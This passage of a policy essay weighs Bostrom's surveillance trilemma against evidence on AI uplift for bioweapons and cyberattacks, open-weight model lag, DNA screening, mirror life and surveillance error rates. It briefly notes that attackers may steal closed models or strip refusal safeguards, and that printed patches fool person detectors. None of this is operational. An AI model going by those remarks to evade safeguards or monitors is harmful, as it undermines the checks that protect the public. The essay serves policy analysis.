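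Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells. In that task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6.

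Participants' experience is consistent with AI having a modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to find it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because it was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for those models and those users.

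The study's other limits could make it overstate or understate the risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately, so a real project would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

AISI's tests were more worrying. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, published by Transformer, reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The two results are compatible, since AI may help a great deal with the plan and much less with the manual work that follows. If so, the shortage of practical skill still limits the number of capable attackers, but automated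 laboratories could later weaken that limit. No comparable trial has yet tested beginners with models from 2026.

### The COVID-19 record

The trial concerns attackers, and the best evidence on how fast people can respond to a new disease comes from 2020. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January. The American company Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. On 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared, Britain became the first country to authorize a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech.

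So inventing a vaccine took very little of that time. Most of it went on trials and building up production, and a better AI system for designing molecules would do little to shorten either. Getting the vaccine to people took longer still. A year after the British authorization, just over half the world's population had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

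Countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths by the day of that authorization. The true number was probably much higher. The World Health Organization later estimated that deaths exceeded the expected number by about 4.5 million in 2020 and about 10 million in 2021. The vaccines came late, but they still prevented an estimated 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year, according to Watson and colleagues in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022).

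For a disease like COVID-19, a defence that takes nearly a year is well worth having. A deadlier disease might leave too little time. In October 2020 a World Health Organization official estimated that about a tenth of humanity, or 780 million people, had already caught the virus. If it had killed half of them, 390 million people would have died before any vaccine was ready. The number would presumably have been lower, because people would have taken far more care to avoid such a disease. A toll of 390 million is also well short of the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition of devastation, though an economic collapse might meet the definition.

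A faster response would help a great deal. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and the total doubles every week. After 100 days, about 2 million people would have caught the disease. After six months, nearly everyone would have caught it if nothing slowed it down. These numbers are invented, but they show why having a vaccine after 100 days rather than 326 could lead to a very different outcome.

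AI may speed up parts of this work, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, warns that building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also advance offensive capabilities, sometimes in unpredictable ways. It cites one study suggesting that biology currently favours attack and that AI may increase that advantage. The report leaves open how to influence the balance between attack and defence, but advises policymakers to consider both the immediate value of a defensive technology and the new harms it could make possible.

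Having the better AI may not be enough for defenders either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a very capable system for predicting how proteins behave, which might still not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker system. Defenders with the best systems are better placed to find software flaws before attackers do, because both sides are doing much the same job, but in biology the defender's job may be harder than the attacker's.

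### How much time defenders get

Toner's adaptation buffer depends on how soon a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. A rough measure of this is the lag between the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and the best open-weight ones. A company can monitor the use of a closed model, ban abusive users or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people have copies of an open-weight model.

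AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber ability in October 2026.

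A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test. If time horizons double every 4.7 months and open-weight models lag by four to seven months, the best closed models can do tasks about two to three times as long. Defenders with access to those models have an advantage for as long as they keep getting the newest ones first.

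Here is how the lag compares with some of the delays on the defenders' side:

| What has to happen | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models match the closed frontier on cyber tasks | 4–7 months (AISI), 6–7 months (Barry) |
| Hospitals install a Windows fix that already exists | More than 59 days for those that WannaCry hit |
| Operators repair old software in power grids and waterworks | Years, sometimes decades (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
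| Scientists get from a new virus's genome to an authorized vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19 |
| Half the world receives a first dose | Nearly another year for COVID-19 |

The comparison is rough. AISI measured the lag only for cyber tasks and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the figure of four to seven months may not apply to biology. The lag is also only part of an attacker's delay. Once they have a capable model, a criminal still has to plan the attack, and a terrorist making a biological weapon still has to do the laboratory work. But some attackers will steal a closed model or get round its safeguards instead of waiting for an open-weight one.

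Stockpiles get neglected, just as old software does. The United States handed out much of its emergency stock of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and hadn't fully replaced them when COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later. Factories could have made the masks in a fraction of that time, though clinical trials can't be sped up in the same way.

### Where defence can keep up

Defenders have a good chance of keeping up when a program's makers can use the best AI to find flaws and can update users automatically. The makers of major browsers and phones can do both, though the Firefox result suggests that they must now ship fixes faster. If new flaws don't arrive faster than defenders can find them, the supply is finite, and continued progress could eventually leave attackers with little to exploit.

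However, a buffer of four to seven months is far too short to replace old equipment in hospitals, schools and waterworks, and each new generation of models starts another buffer before the work is done. Serious attacks on these places look likely, but the harm is usually limited, and the best response is to spend money on them soon. Watching the whole population would help little, because surveillance at home doesn't stop a ransomware gang abroad from using a flaw that has gone unfixed for years.

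Disease gives the trilemma its best remaining support. People couldn't stop a fast and very lethal epidemic by vaccinating at the speed of 2020, and nobody has shown that they could do it by vaccinating faster. The outcome would then depend on defences already in place, and no country yet has enough clean indoor air, stored masks and spare factory capacity to test premise 4 for such a disease. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill still kept most beginners from making a virus, which is some reason to think there is time to build these defences.

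The evidence on drones and missiles is mostly theoretical. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis suggests that more spending on both sides would make missile attacks harder to stop, but it reaches no conclusion about drone swarms. Each missile or drone does limited damage, so the danger is that someone could launch an enormous number of them, and a stockpile of ten million drones is much easier to notice than a vial of a pathogen.

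## Narrower controls as a fourth option

Critics of the trilemma propose narrower controls as a fourth option, between mass surveillance and doing nothing. A vial of a pathogen is hard to notice, but making the pathogen requires a laboratory, some training and the right materials. A government could monitor those instead of everyone.

Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some types of biological laboratory, and licences for amateur genetic engineers. He doubts that the benefits of their hobby, such as glow-in-the-dark house plants, are worth the risk. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people don't buy machines to make their own. He thinks anyone trying to protect civilization in practice might be wise to start with partial measures like these, although he doesn't consider them general solutions.

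### Controlling a scarce input

In the 1970s the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude nuclear bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out such a design. Nielsen, who retells the story, points out that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium, and that governments control its distribution under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The scarcity of plutonium therefore still made a bomb hard to build, even though the design was more or less public.

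An input is worth controlling if attackers can't do without it and can't make it themselves. It helps if only a few firms sell it, because inspectors then have few places to visit. It also helps if most people have no honest use for it, because then the checks inconvenience hardly anyone.

A few careless suppliers can undo much of this. Suppose 95 per cent of suppliers check their orders, and a check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets through about 15 per cent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't check gets through every time. Better checks at the careful firms would not stop the second attacker. If the remaining 5 per cent of suppliers start checking, both attackers' chances fall to 10 per cent per order, and a refused order may also lead the police to them.

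The same weakness affects checks on people. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States has vetted laboratory staff who handle dangerous pathogens. Bostrom notes that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. He also notes that the rules mostly cover samples of microbes, while information and technology are becoming the bigger worry.

Controls can also stop working over time. Barnett and Scher observe that training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialized chips, which makes it fairly easy for states to see what their rivals are doing, but they warn that this could change. Safeguards that make AI models refuse dangerous requests, another narrow control, work only until someone removes them.

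### Screening orders for DNA

The beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't have to obtain their own materials. A real attacker who wanted to make a virus from its genetic sequence would need the DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening involves no cameras and doesn't affect most people, because they never order DNA.

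The US government first published guidance on screening in 2010, as voluntary good practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarizes the new rules, under which scientists with federal life-science money had to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from suppliers that complied.

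President Trump rescinded the order behind the framework in January 2025. In May, he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff wrote to the office that over 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new version existed (Ossoff 2026).

Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended to the office that by January 2026 federally funded scientists be required to buy only from companies whose screening had passed an outside assessment. ARI, an American advocacy group, points out in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that buyers without federal money can ignore such a funding condition. It therefore wants Congress to give the government clear authority over all DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines.

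In January 2026, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill that would close much of this gap. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require screening by every company selling to American customers and would have auditors test the companies with mock attacks. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which lists the bill as introduced but no further along.

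DNA screening is among the least intrusive security measures and has support from both parties, yet the United States went more than a year without settling its rules. That delay is a reason to doubt that governments will adopt narrow controls in time. But it is weak evidence that the controls don't work, since the government has never required every supplier to screen.

### Mirror life

Scientists have so far done better with mirror bacteria, a technology that doesn't exist yet. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and natural life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of the opposite forms.

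In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognize mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and the organisms that eat bacteria might not keep them in check. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the group published a 299-page technical analysis with the warning and thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with engineered safety features, unless compelling new evidence shows that the danger isn't extraordinary.

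Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror bacteria had wanted to build a mirror cell. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they started work towards one around 2018. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who very rarely call for a ban.

Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the size of the danger is uncertain. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes one critic, Perrin, who thought the warning contained too little about how immune systems could respond and the many existing drugs that might help.

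Researchers responded quickly. In February 2025, nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it wouldn't pose severe risks. In Think Global Health, some of the signatories write that they know of no scientist who still aims to make it. They could easily have missed a secret project, but most people with the relevant skills seem to have stopped pursuing it.

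Funders have been less consistent. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation says it won't support attempts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'*. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* contrasts that guidance with the position of UNESCO's bioethics committee, which recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

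In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research (roughly, experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful). *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) notes that a footnote to the list mentions the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal support for up to five years. But the ban covers only federal money. Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026) notes that no government has yet outlawed mirror life and that controlling privately funded research would require Congress to act.

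The same policy shows how a control can spread beyond its target. It covers all pathogens instead of a fixed list. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

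Mirror life was easy to give up. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a small field with little funding, and NTI's *Risky Business* says mirror life has no practical benefit. Companies with customers and shareholders would find it much harder to abandon a product. Even for mirror life, professionals disagree about a ban. In a survey reported in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27 per cent supported prohibiting research aimed at mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed it and the rest were unsure. However, 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

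The restraint also has to last as making mirror life gets easier. Mirror versions of single molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so hardly anyone wants to stop that work. The UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. A presentation at the National Academies (2025) suggested monitoring purchases of short pieces of mirror DNA and working out in advance which technologies would make a mirror organism possible.

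### Mapping technologies in advance

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, wants to do this for technology in general. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible inventions and the links between them, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, where a player must discover one thing before the next becomes available. People could use the map to look for the black balls and leave them in the urn. He offers the map, together with a proposal about totalitarianism, as an addition to Bostrom's policies.

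He objects that the urn makes invention look like luck. Engineers develop, test and improve a technology in steps they can explain, usually starting from something that already exists, so a new technology is rarely a complete surprise. If people can see where a line of research leads, they can redirect it instead of waiting for a weapon to appear and then policing its users.

Bostrom partly anticipates this. He admits that holding back selected technologies makes no sense if the colour of each ball is completely unpredictable, so he suggests imagining that the balls also have textures that hint at their colour. He also imagines that some balls are tied together with string, so that pulling out one brings others with it.

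Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, each representing a possible invention, and ten are black, meaning they would cause disasters. An imperfect method of identifying the black balls flags nine of them, but also flags a tenth of the harmless ones. A society that gives up every flagged invention loses 99 harmless ones to avoid nine disasters. That may be worthwhile, but one black ball would remain in the urn without anyone suspecting it.

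Ćirković rejects the objection that the task is hopelessly complicated. A car has tens of thousands of parts, he argues, but a good mechanic can still find the fault because he has a rough mental map of which groups of parts do what. Ćirković adds that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as when the philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. He concludes that sceptics have to prove that such a map can't exist.

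The mechanic is a poor comparison, though. Mechanics have seen many broken cars, and somebody designed every part they look at. Anyone mapping future technology has to include discoveries nobody has made, and has no past case of an invention destroying the world to learn from. Even people who know a field well can miss what a new discovery makes possible. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and insisted, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

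Mirror life suggests that mapping can work for technologies that are not too far off. Scientists identified the danger at least a decade early by combining what they already knew about chemistry, immunology and ecology. That is a good reason to fund more such studies, even if a complete map isn't possible.

However, attackers could also use the map to decide where to look. Nielsen compares this to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-hungry people to start what became the leading AI companies. The people drawing the map would have to keep parts of it secret, and secrets of this kind tend to leak.

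### Limiting what a watcher learns

The controls described so far limit who gets watched. A different approach is to watch widely but design the system so that the watcher learns very little.

Nielsen calls his version "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to do most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't have a design, but he is optimistic because most surveillance agencies have worked with little outside oversight or competition and have put the regime's interests first, so nobody has seriously tried the obvious improvements. He is also surprised that Apple, which knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about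 most citizens, seems to have done people so little harm.

Bostrom is slightly more specific. In what he calls structured transparency, a surveillance system runs only if several independent parties agree, and each official sees only the facts they need, with names and faces removed where possible. He also imagines sending suspicious footage, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would get the full version only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigating. He admits that such a system could have hidden flaws, and that other governments might copy the surveillance without the safeguards.

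An AI monitor might reveal even less. It could inspect a laboratory's records or a person's messages, report only "alarm" or "no alarm", and then have its memory wiped. No human would read the material, and no archive would exist for a later government to search. The American DNA bill includes a similar but more limited measure. A customer could split a dangerous sequence between several companies so that no single order looks suspicious, and under the bill the companies would be expected to detect this while protecting their customers' privacy.

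Wiping the memory protects against leaks and the misuse of old files, but whoever controls the monitor can still change what sets off the alarm. A system built to detect bomb-making could later be used to find strike organizers, and its one-word reports would be just as useful for that. The monitor would also raise false alarms. Suppose it watches eight billion people, catches all 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000 each year. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every plotter, and investigators would have to look into all of their lives.

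In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the novelist David Brin prefers to let everyone use surveillance cameras. He argues that cheap cameras will spread regardless of the law, and that a law reserving them for the authorities would give people only an illusion of privacy. If citizens can watch officials too, they can catch those who abuse their power, and he thinks they could protect a core of private life by catching snoopers in the same way.

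The security expert Bruce Schneier called this a myth in 2008, because it ignores differences in power. If you and a police officer can read each other's messages, only the officer can arrest the other. Brin rejected the criticism, and filming the police has sometimes exposed abuses. But this happened where courts and newspapers could act on the film, so mutual transparency seems to depend on institutions that already restrain the powerful. It also adds more surveillance in an attempt to make surveillance safer, so it offers little to anyone who wants to avoid being watched.

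### A fourth option or a mild version of the other two

Defenders of the trilemma reply that narrower controls are mild forms of surveillance and policing, not a fourth option. On this view, a company that checks its customers is watching them, and a state that fines the company for not checking is using force.

The defenders have a point about policing, because a compulsory screening law uses force to keep a dangerous capability from people. Their point is weaker for surveillance, which in the trilemma means watching the whole population. The voluntary halt on mirror life fits neither definition, though a law against mirror life would be policing.

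This part of the dispute is about words, and defenders of the trilemma can define policing broadly if they want to. But if a fine for a careless DNA company counts as policing, the trilemma is much less alarming, because a society can choose policing and remain about as free as it is now. Anyone who concludes that free societies must give up their privacy still has to show that nothing milder would be enough, and the definition of policing doesn't show that.

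How much intrusion a danger requires is a factual question, and the answer varies with the technology:

| Control | Who gets watched or restricted | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | People who order DNA | A supplier that doesn't screen, or a machine at home |
| Checks on laboratory staff | People who work with dangerous pathogens | A laboratory in a country with laxer rules |
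| Tracking AI chips | Owners of large computing clusters | AI that needs far fewer chips |
| Refusing to fund mirror life | A small field of research | A private or foreign funder |

Every control in the table depends on something that most people don't have. Narrow controls fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in the easy nukes story, because a government can't usefully vet everyone who buys a battery.

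Bostrom mentions one intermediate measure for that case. The state could require only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern", rather than everyone, to wear a device with cameras and microphones. This would be far less intrusive for everyone else, but it works only if the attackers are on the list. If the list included 90 per cent of an apocalyptic residual of 8,000, the other 800 would remain unwatched, and with easy nukes they could still destroy hundreds of cities.

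## Whether surveillance and policing would lower the total risk

In the trilemma, a high risk of catastrophe is the consequence of refusing surveillance and policing. This makes sense only if they would make people safer. A detector could miss too many plotters to be much use, and a state strong enough to watch everybody could cause a catastrophe itself.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with an imaginary system he calls the High-tech Panopticon, after a prison design that let a guard see any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where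 an officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who keep refusing to stop a forbidden activity may face arrest. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

Encrypting messages wouldn't help a plotter, because the cameras would capture whatever the plotter typed. The software would blur intimate body parts, and people and AI systems would watch the officers for abuse.

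Bostrom calculates that if the cost falls to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That comes to $1.12 trillion a year for 8 billion people. In 2019 the bill would have been slightly over 1 per cent of GDP at market exchange rates, though under 1 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries. The $140 is more uncertain, because it is a hypothetical price and not an estimate. But the officers' pay alone wouldn't make the system unaffordable. If the software raised one alarm per person per month and each took five minutes to review, the world would need about 4.4 million full-time officers. Paying them $30,000 a year each would use about an eighth of the budget.

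Bostrom thinks surveillance on this scale could also nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. People might cooperate more with strangers if they had less reason to fear them. But an intolerant majority or the followers of a dominant ideology could impose their views on every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could not stay anonymous. Others might stick to bland, safe opinions because the system recorded everything they said.

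### How many plotters a detector would miss

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million is planning mass destruction, or 8,000 among 8 billion people. A detector flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If it screens everyone once a year, each year it flags 7,920 plotters, misses 80 and also flags about 8 million innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged is a plotter.

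Whether 80 misses are tolerable depends on whether the harm is bounded. If every plotter who escapes notice kills 100 people, the detector cuts yearly deaths from 800,000 to 8,000, which is still terrible but far below the number of murders already committed worldwide each year. If a single success can devastate civilization, 80 misses would almost certainly lead to that outcome. Even if each missed plotter had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be 98 per cent. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the detector could miss only about one plotter every five years, which means catching 99.9975 per cent of them.

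A second check with the same accuracy would help, but how it helps depends on what the authorities do when the checks disagree:

| Rule | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 80 | 8 million |
| Act only if both checks raise the alarm | 159 | 8,000 |
| Act if either check raises the alarm | About 1 | 16 million |

These figures hold only if the software and the officer make unrelated mistakes. But both might flag an amateur chemist for the same reasons, and a plotter who has learned to look harmless might fool both.

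The false alarms may be easier to live with than the misses, since a flag might lead only to a question through the tag, and only one person in a thousand would get one. But the tag runs all day, and if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day instead of every year, there would be nearly 3 billion false alarms a year. The authorities might also do more than ask questions. Bostrom expects that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If everyone flagged by the detector in the example were locked up after a single check, there would be a thousand innocent people locked up for every real plotter.

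More evidence helps most when an attack takes a long time to prepare. Suppose the system has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a plot in any given week. A plotter who needs 20 weeks has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of staying hidden, while one who needs a single week has a 70 per cent chance. As Bostrom notes, it also helps if the preparations look different from activities nobody wants to forbid. The need for time is awkward for the trilemma, because a bomb that anyone can make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon seems to be the strongest case for surveillance, but would also be among the hardest weapons to detect in time.

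Plotters would also try to beat the detector. *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) showed that a person holding up a printed, coloured patch could hide from software that detects people. A human officer would spot the person at once, but in the Panopticon no officer looks at the feed until the software raises the alarm.

Gaps in coverage could matter more than the detector's errors. Bostrom says that if one person could use a germ to kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack close monitoring of its citizens or something equally reliable. If countries with 5 per cent of the world's people refused, and plotters were spread evenly across the world's population, 400 plotters would go unwatched. That is five times as many as the detector misses, and others could join them by moving to those countries.

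The remaining states would have to persuade these countries or force them, and policing by force can produce false alarms of its own. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely on the grounds that it had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people.

### Bulk phone records in the United States

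To try to find terrorists, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls, though not what people said in them, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The report is by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent government agency with members from both main parties. A special court renewed the NSA's permission about every 90 days. *The Guardian* revealed the programme in June 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

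Analysts would start from a suspect's phone number, look up its contacts, then look up those numbers' contacts, and so on for up to three steps. If each number has 75 new contacts, three steps reach about 420,000 numbers, nearly all of which would belong to innocent people.

PCLOB was in a good position to find any successes. Its members received classified briefings and documents, watched a demonstration at the NSA, and let the intelligence agencies fact-check the board's analysis of the programme's effectiveness. Yet they couldn't identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*. FreeGovInfo also quotes the board's finding that the programme had never directly contributed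 to discovering an unknown plot.

The board recommended ending the programme, but two of its five members dissented. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme shouldn't be judged only by whether it has already stopped an attack. That is reasonable, since even a good detector finds little when there are few plots, but the programme had already been running under court orders for about seven years.

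Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under the replacement programme, phone companies kept the records and handed over only those connected to particular suspects. According to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), some board members wrote in 2020 that the new programme had cost at least $100 million. It produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it didn't already have. PCLOB attributes this partly to changes in technology. Those members concluded that the programme wasn't worth its cost, but they thought a better-designed one could succeed.

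The same board was much more positive about a programme that collected the calls and emails of chosen foreigners abroad. In July 2014 it credited that programme with the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases. Phone records reveal much less than a camera on every chest, so the Panopticon might do better than the NSA did with phone records. Still, the comparison suggests that choosing whom to watch can matter more than watching as many people as possible.

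### A surveillance state as a source of catastrophe

Some critics argue that a global surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely, so even someone who cared only about humanity's survival should oppose it. The government could keep watch only while it stayed in power, which would give it a reason to treat dissent as a threat to humanity. The critics expect many people to resist and the rulers to respond with killings and scapegoating. The government might also block inventions that could weaken its control, including ones that would protect people from dangerous weapons, and it would want the most powerful weapons for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global authority could keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state that had given them up tried to build new ones. If a faction with narrower aims captured this authority, no outside country would be left to resist it.

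History supports part of this argument, since governments have often killed huge numbers of their own people. The famine caused by China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions around 1960, and roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population died in less than four years under the Khmer Rouge. No such disaster has come close to killing 15 per cent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, though no government has ever ruled the whole world.

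Extending these cases to a world government is conjecture. Both regimes had a small leadership that tolerated no opposition, and an elected world authority might behave differently, at least at first. Some critics guess that 15 per cent or more of humanity would strongly resist, but they have no survey or model to support the number.

Their argument about incentives is stronger. A government with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily use it. Many states could stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for example, but don't because the subsidies benefit powerful groups. A government that trusted its detectors might also let its vaccine factories and mask stockpiles run down, leaving it less prepared for an attack it missed.

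Bostrom acknowledges several of these dangers. He imagines rulers who would kill a large share of their own people to keep power. Today, the threat of revolt and economic collapse helps deter such rulers, but an AI police force could suppress revolts and robots could replace the workers. He adds that the same technology would probably make rulers so secure and rich that they would have less reason to kill anyone. He also thinks stronger surveillance could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

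### Whether repression creates attackers

Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković bases this argument on Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, the young astrophysicist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Later, while working at a secret military radio base, she receives a message from an alien planet urging humanity to stay silent. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

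Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect". He fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance gradually turns a society totalitarian, its repression drives more people towards mass destruction, and the world becomes more vulnerable.

His evidence is thin. He cites scholars who noticed a fascination with death in totalitarian movements, such as the Spanish Falangists with their slogan "Long live death!", but his main illustration is a novel. Fiction can make the effect easy to imagine, but it can't show how common it is. Even in this novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism. In real life, Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, developed in democratic Japan.

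The evidence about ordinary terrorism is better. *Why Respecting Physical Integrity Rights Reduces Terrorism* (Walsh and Piazza, 2010) found that countries whose governments commit abuses such as torture and political imprisonment tend to suffer more terrorist attacks. It is hard to tell how much repression causes attacks and how much attacks provoke repression. Most terrorists also have political goals and don't want to end civilization, so the finding may not apply to people who do.

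Whether repression would create enough new attackers to outweigh the benefits of surveillance depends on the share of attacks the surveillance stops. If it stops a share *c*, the number of attackers has to grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *c*) before more attacks succeed than would without it. Doubling the number of attackers cancels the benefit of a system that stops half of all attacks, but it would take a hundredfold increase to cancel the benefit of one that stops 99 per cent. The vicious circle is therefore a serious objection to mass surveillance that misses many attacks, but a much weaker one to the nearly perfect kind Bostrom has in mind.

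Ćirković concedes that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon could be necessary. Before it comes to that, he wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and to deradicalize people who might join the apocalyptic residual. He hopes deradicalization will be easier with people who turned against the world because of totalitarian rule, since opposing it suggests they started with sound moral instincts.

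### Controlling AI by force

With AI, critics worry more about policing than about surveillance. People who want to slow AI down often describe a choice between a large risk of extinction and a delay that hardly matters over humanity's long future. Critics reply that enforcing the delay could also lead to tyranny. Whoever enforces it may need to control the world's computing power, and could use that control to make their rule permanent. Such a regime might even be worse than extinction, because it could inflict enormous suffering for a very long time.

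Supporters of control often compare AI chips to uranium, but the critics think this comparison hides how intrusive controls on chips would be. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the power stations without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. The same AI chips can run medical research, translation software or a cyberattack, so identifying the dangerous uses might require checking what everybody does with the chips.

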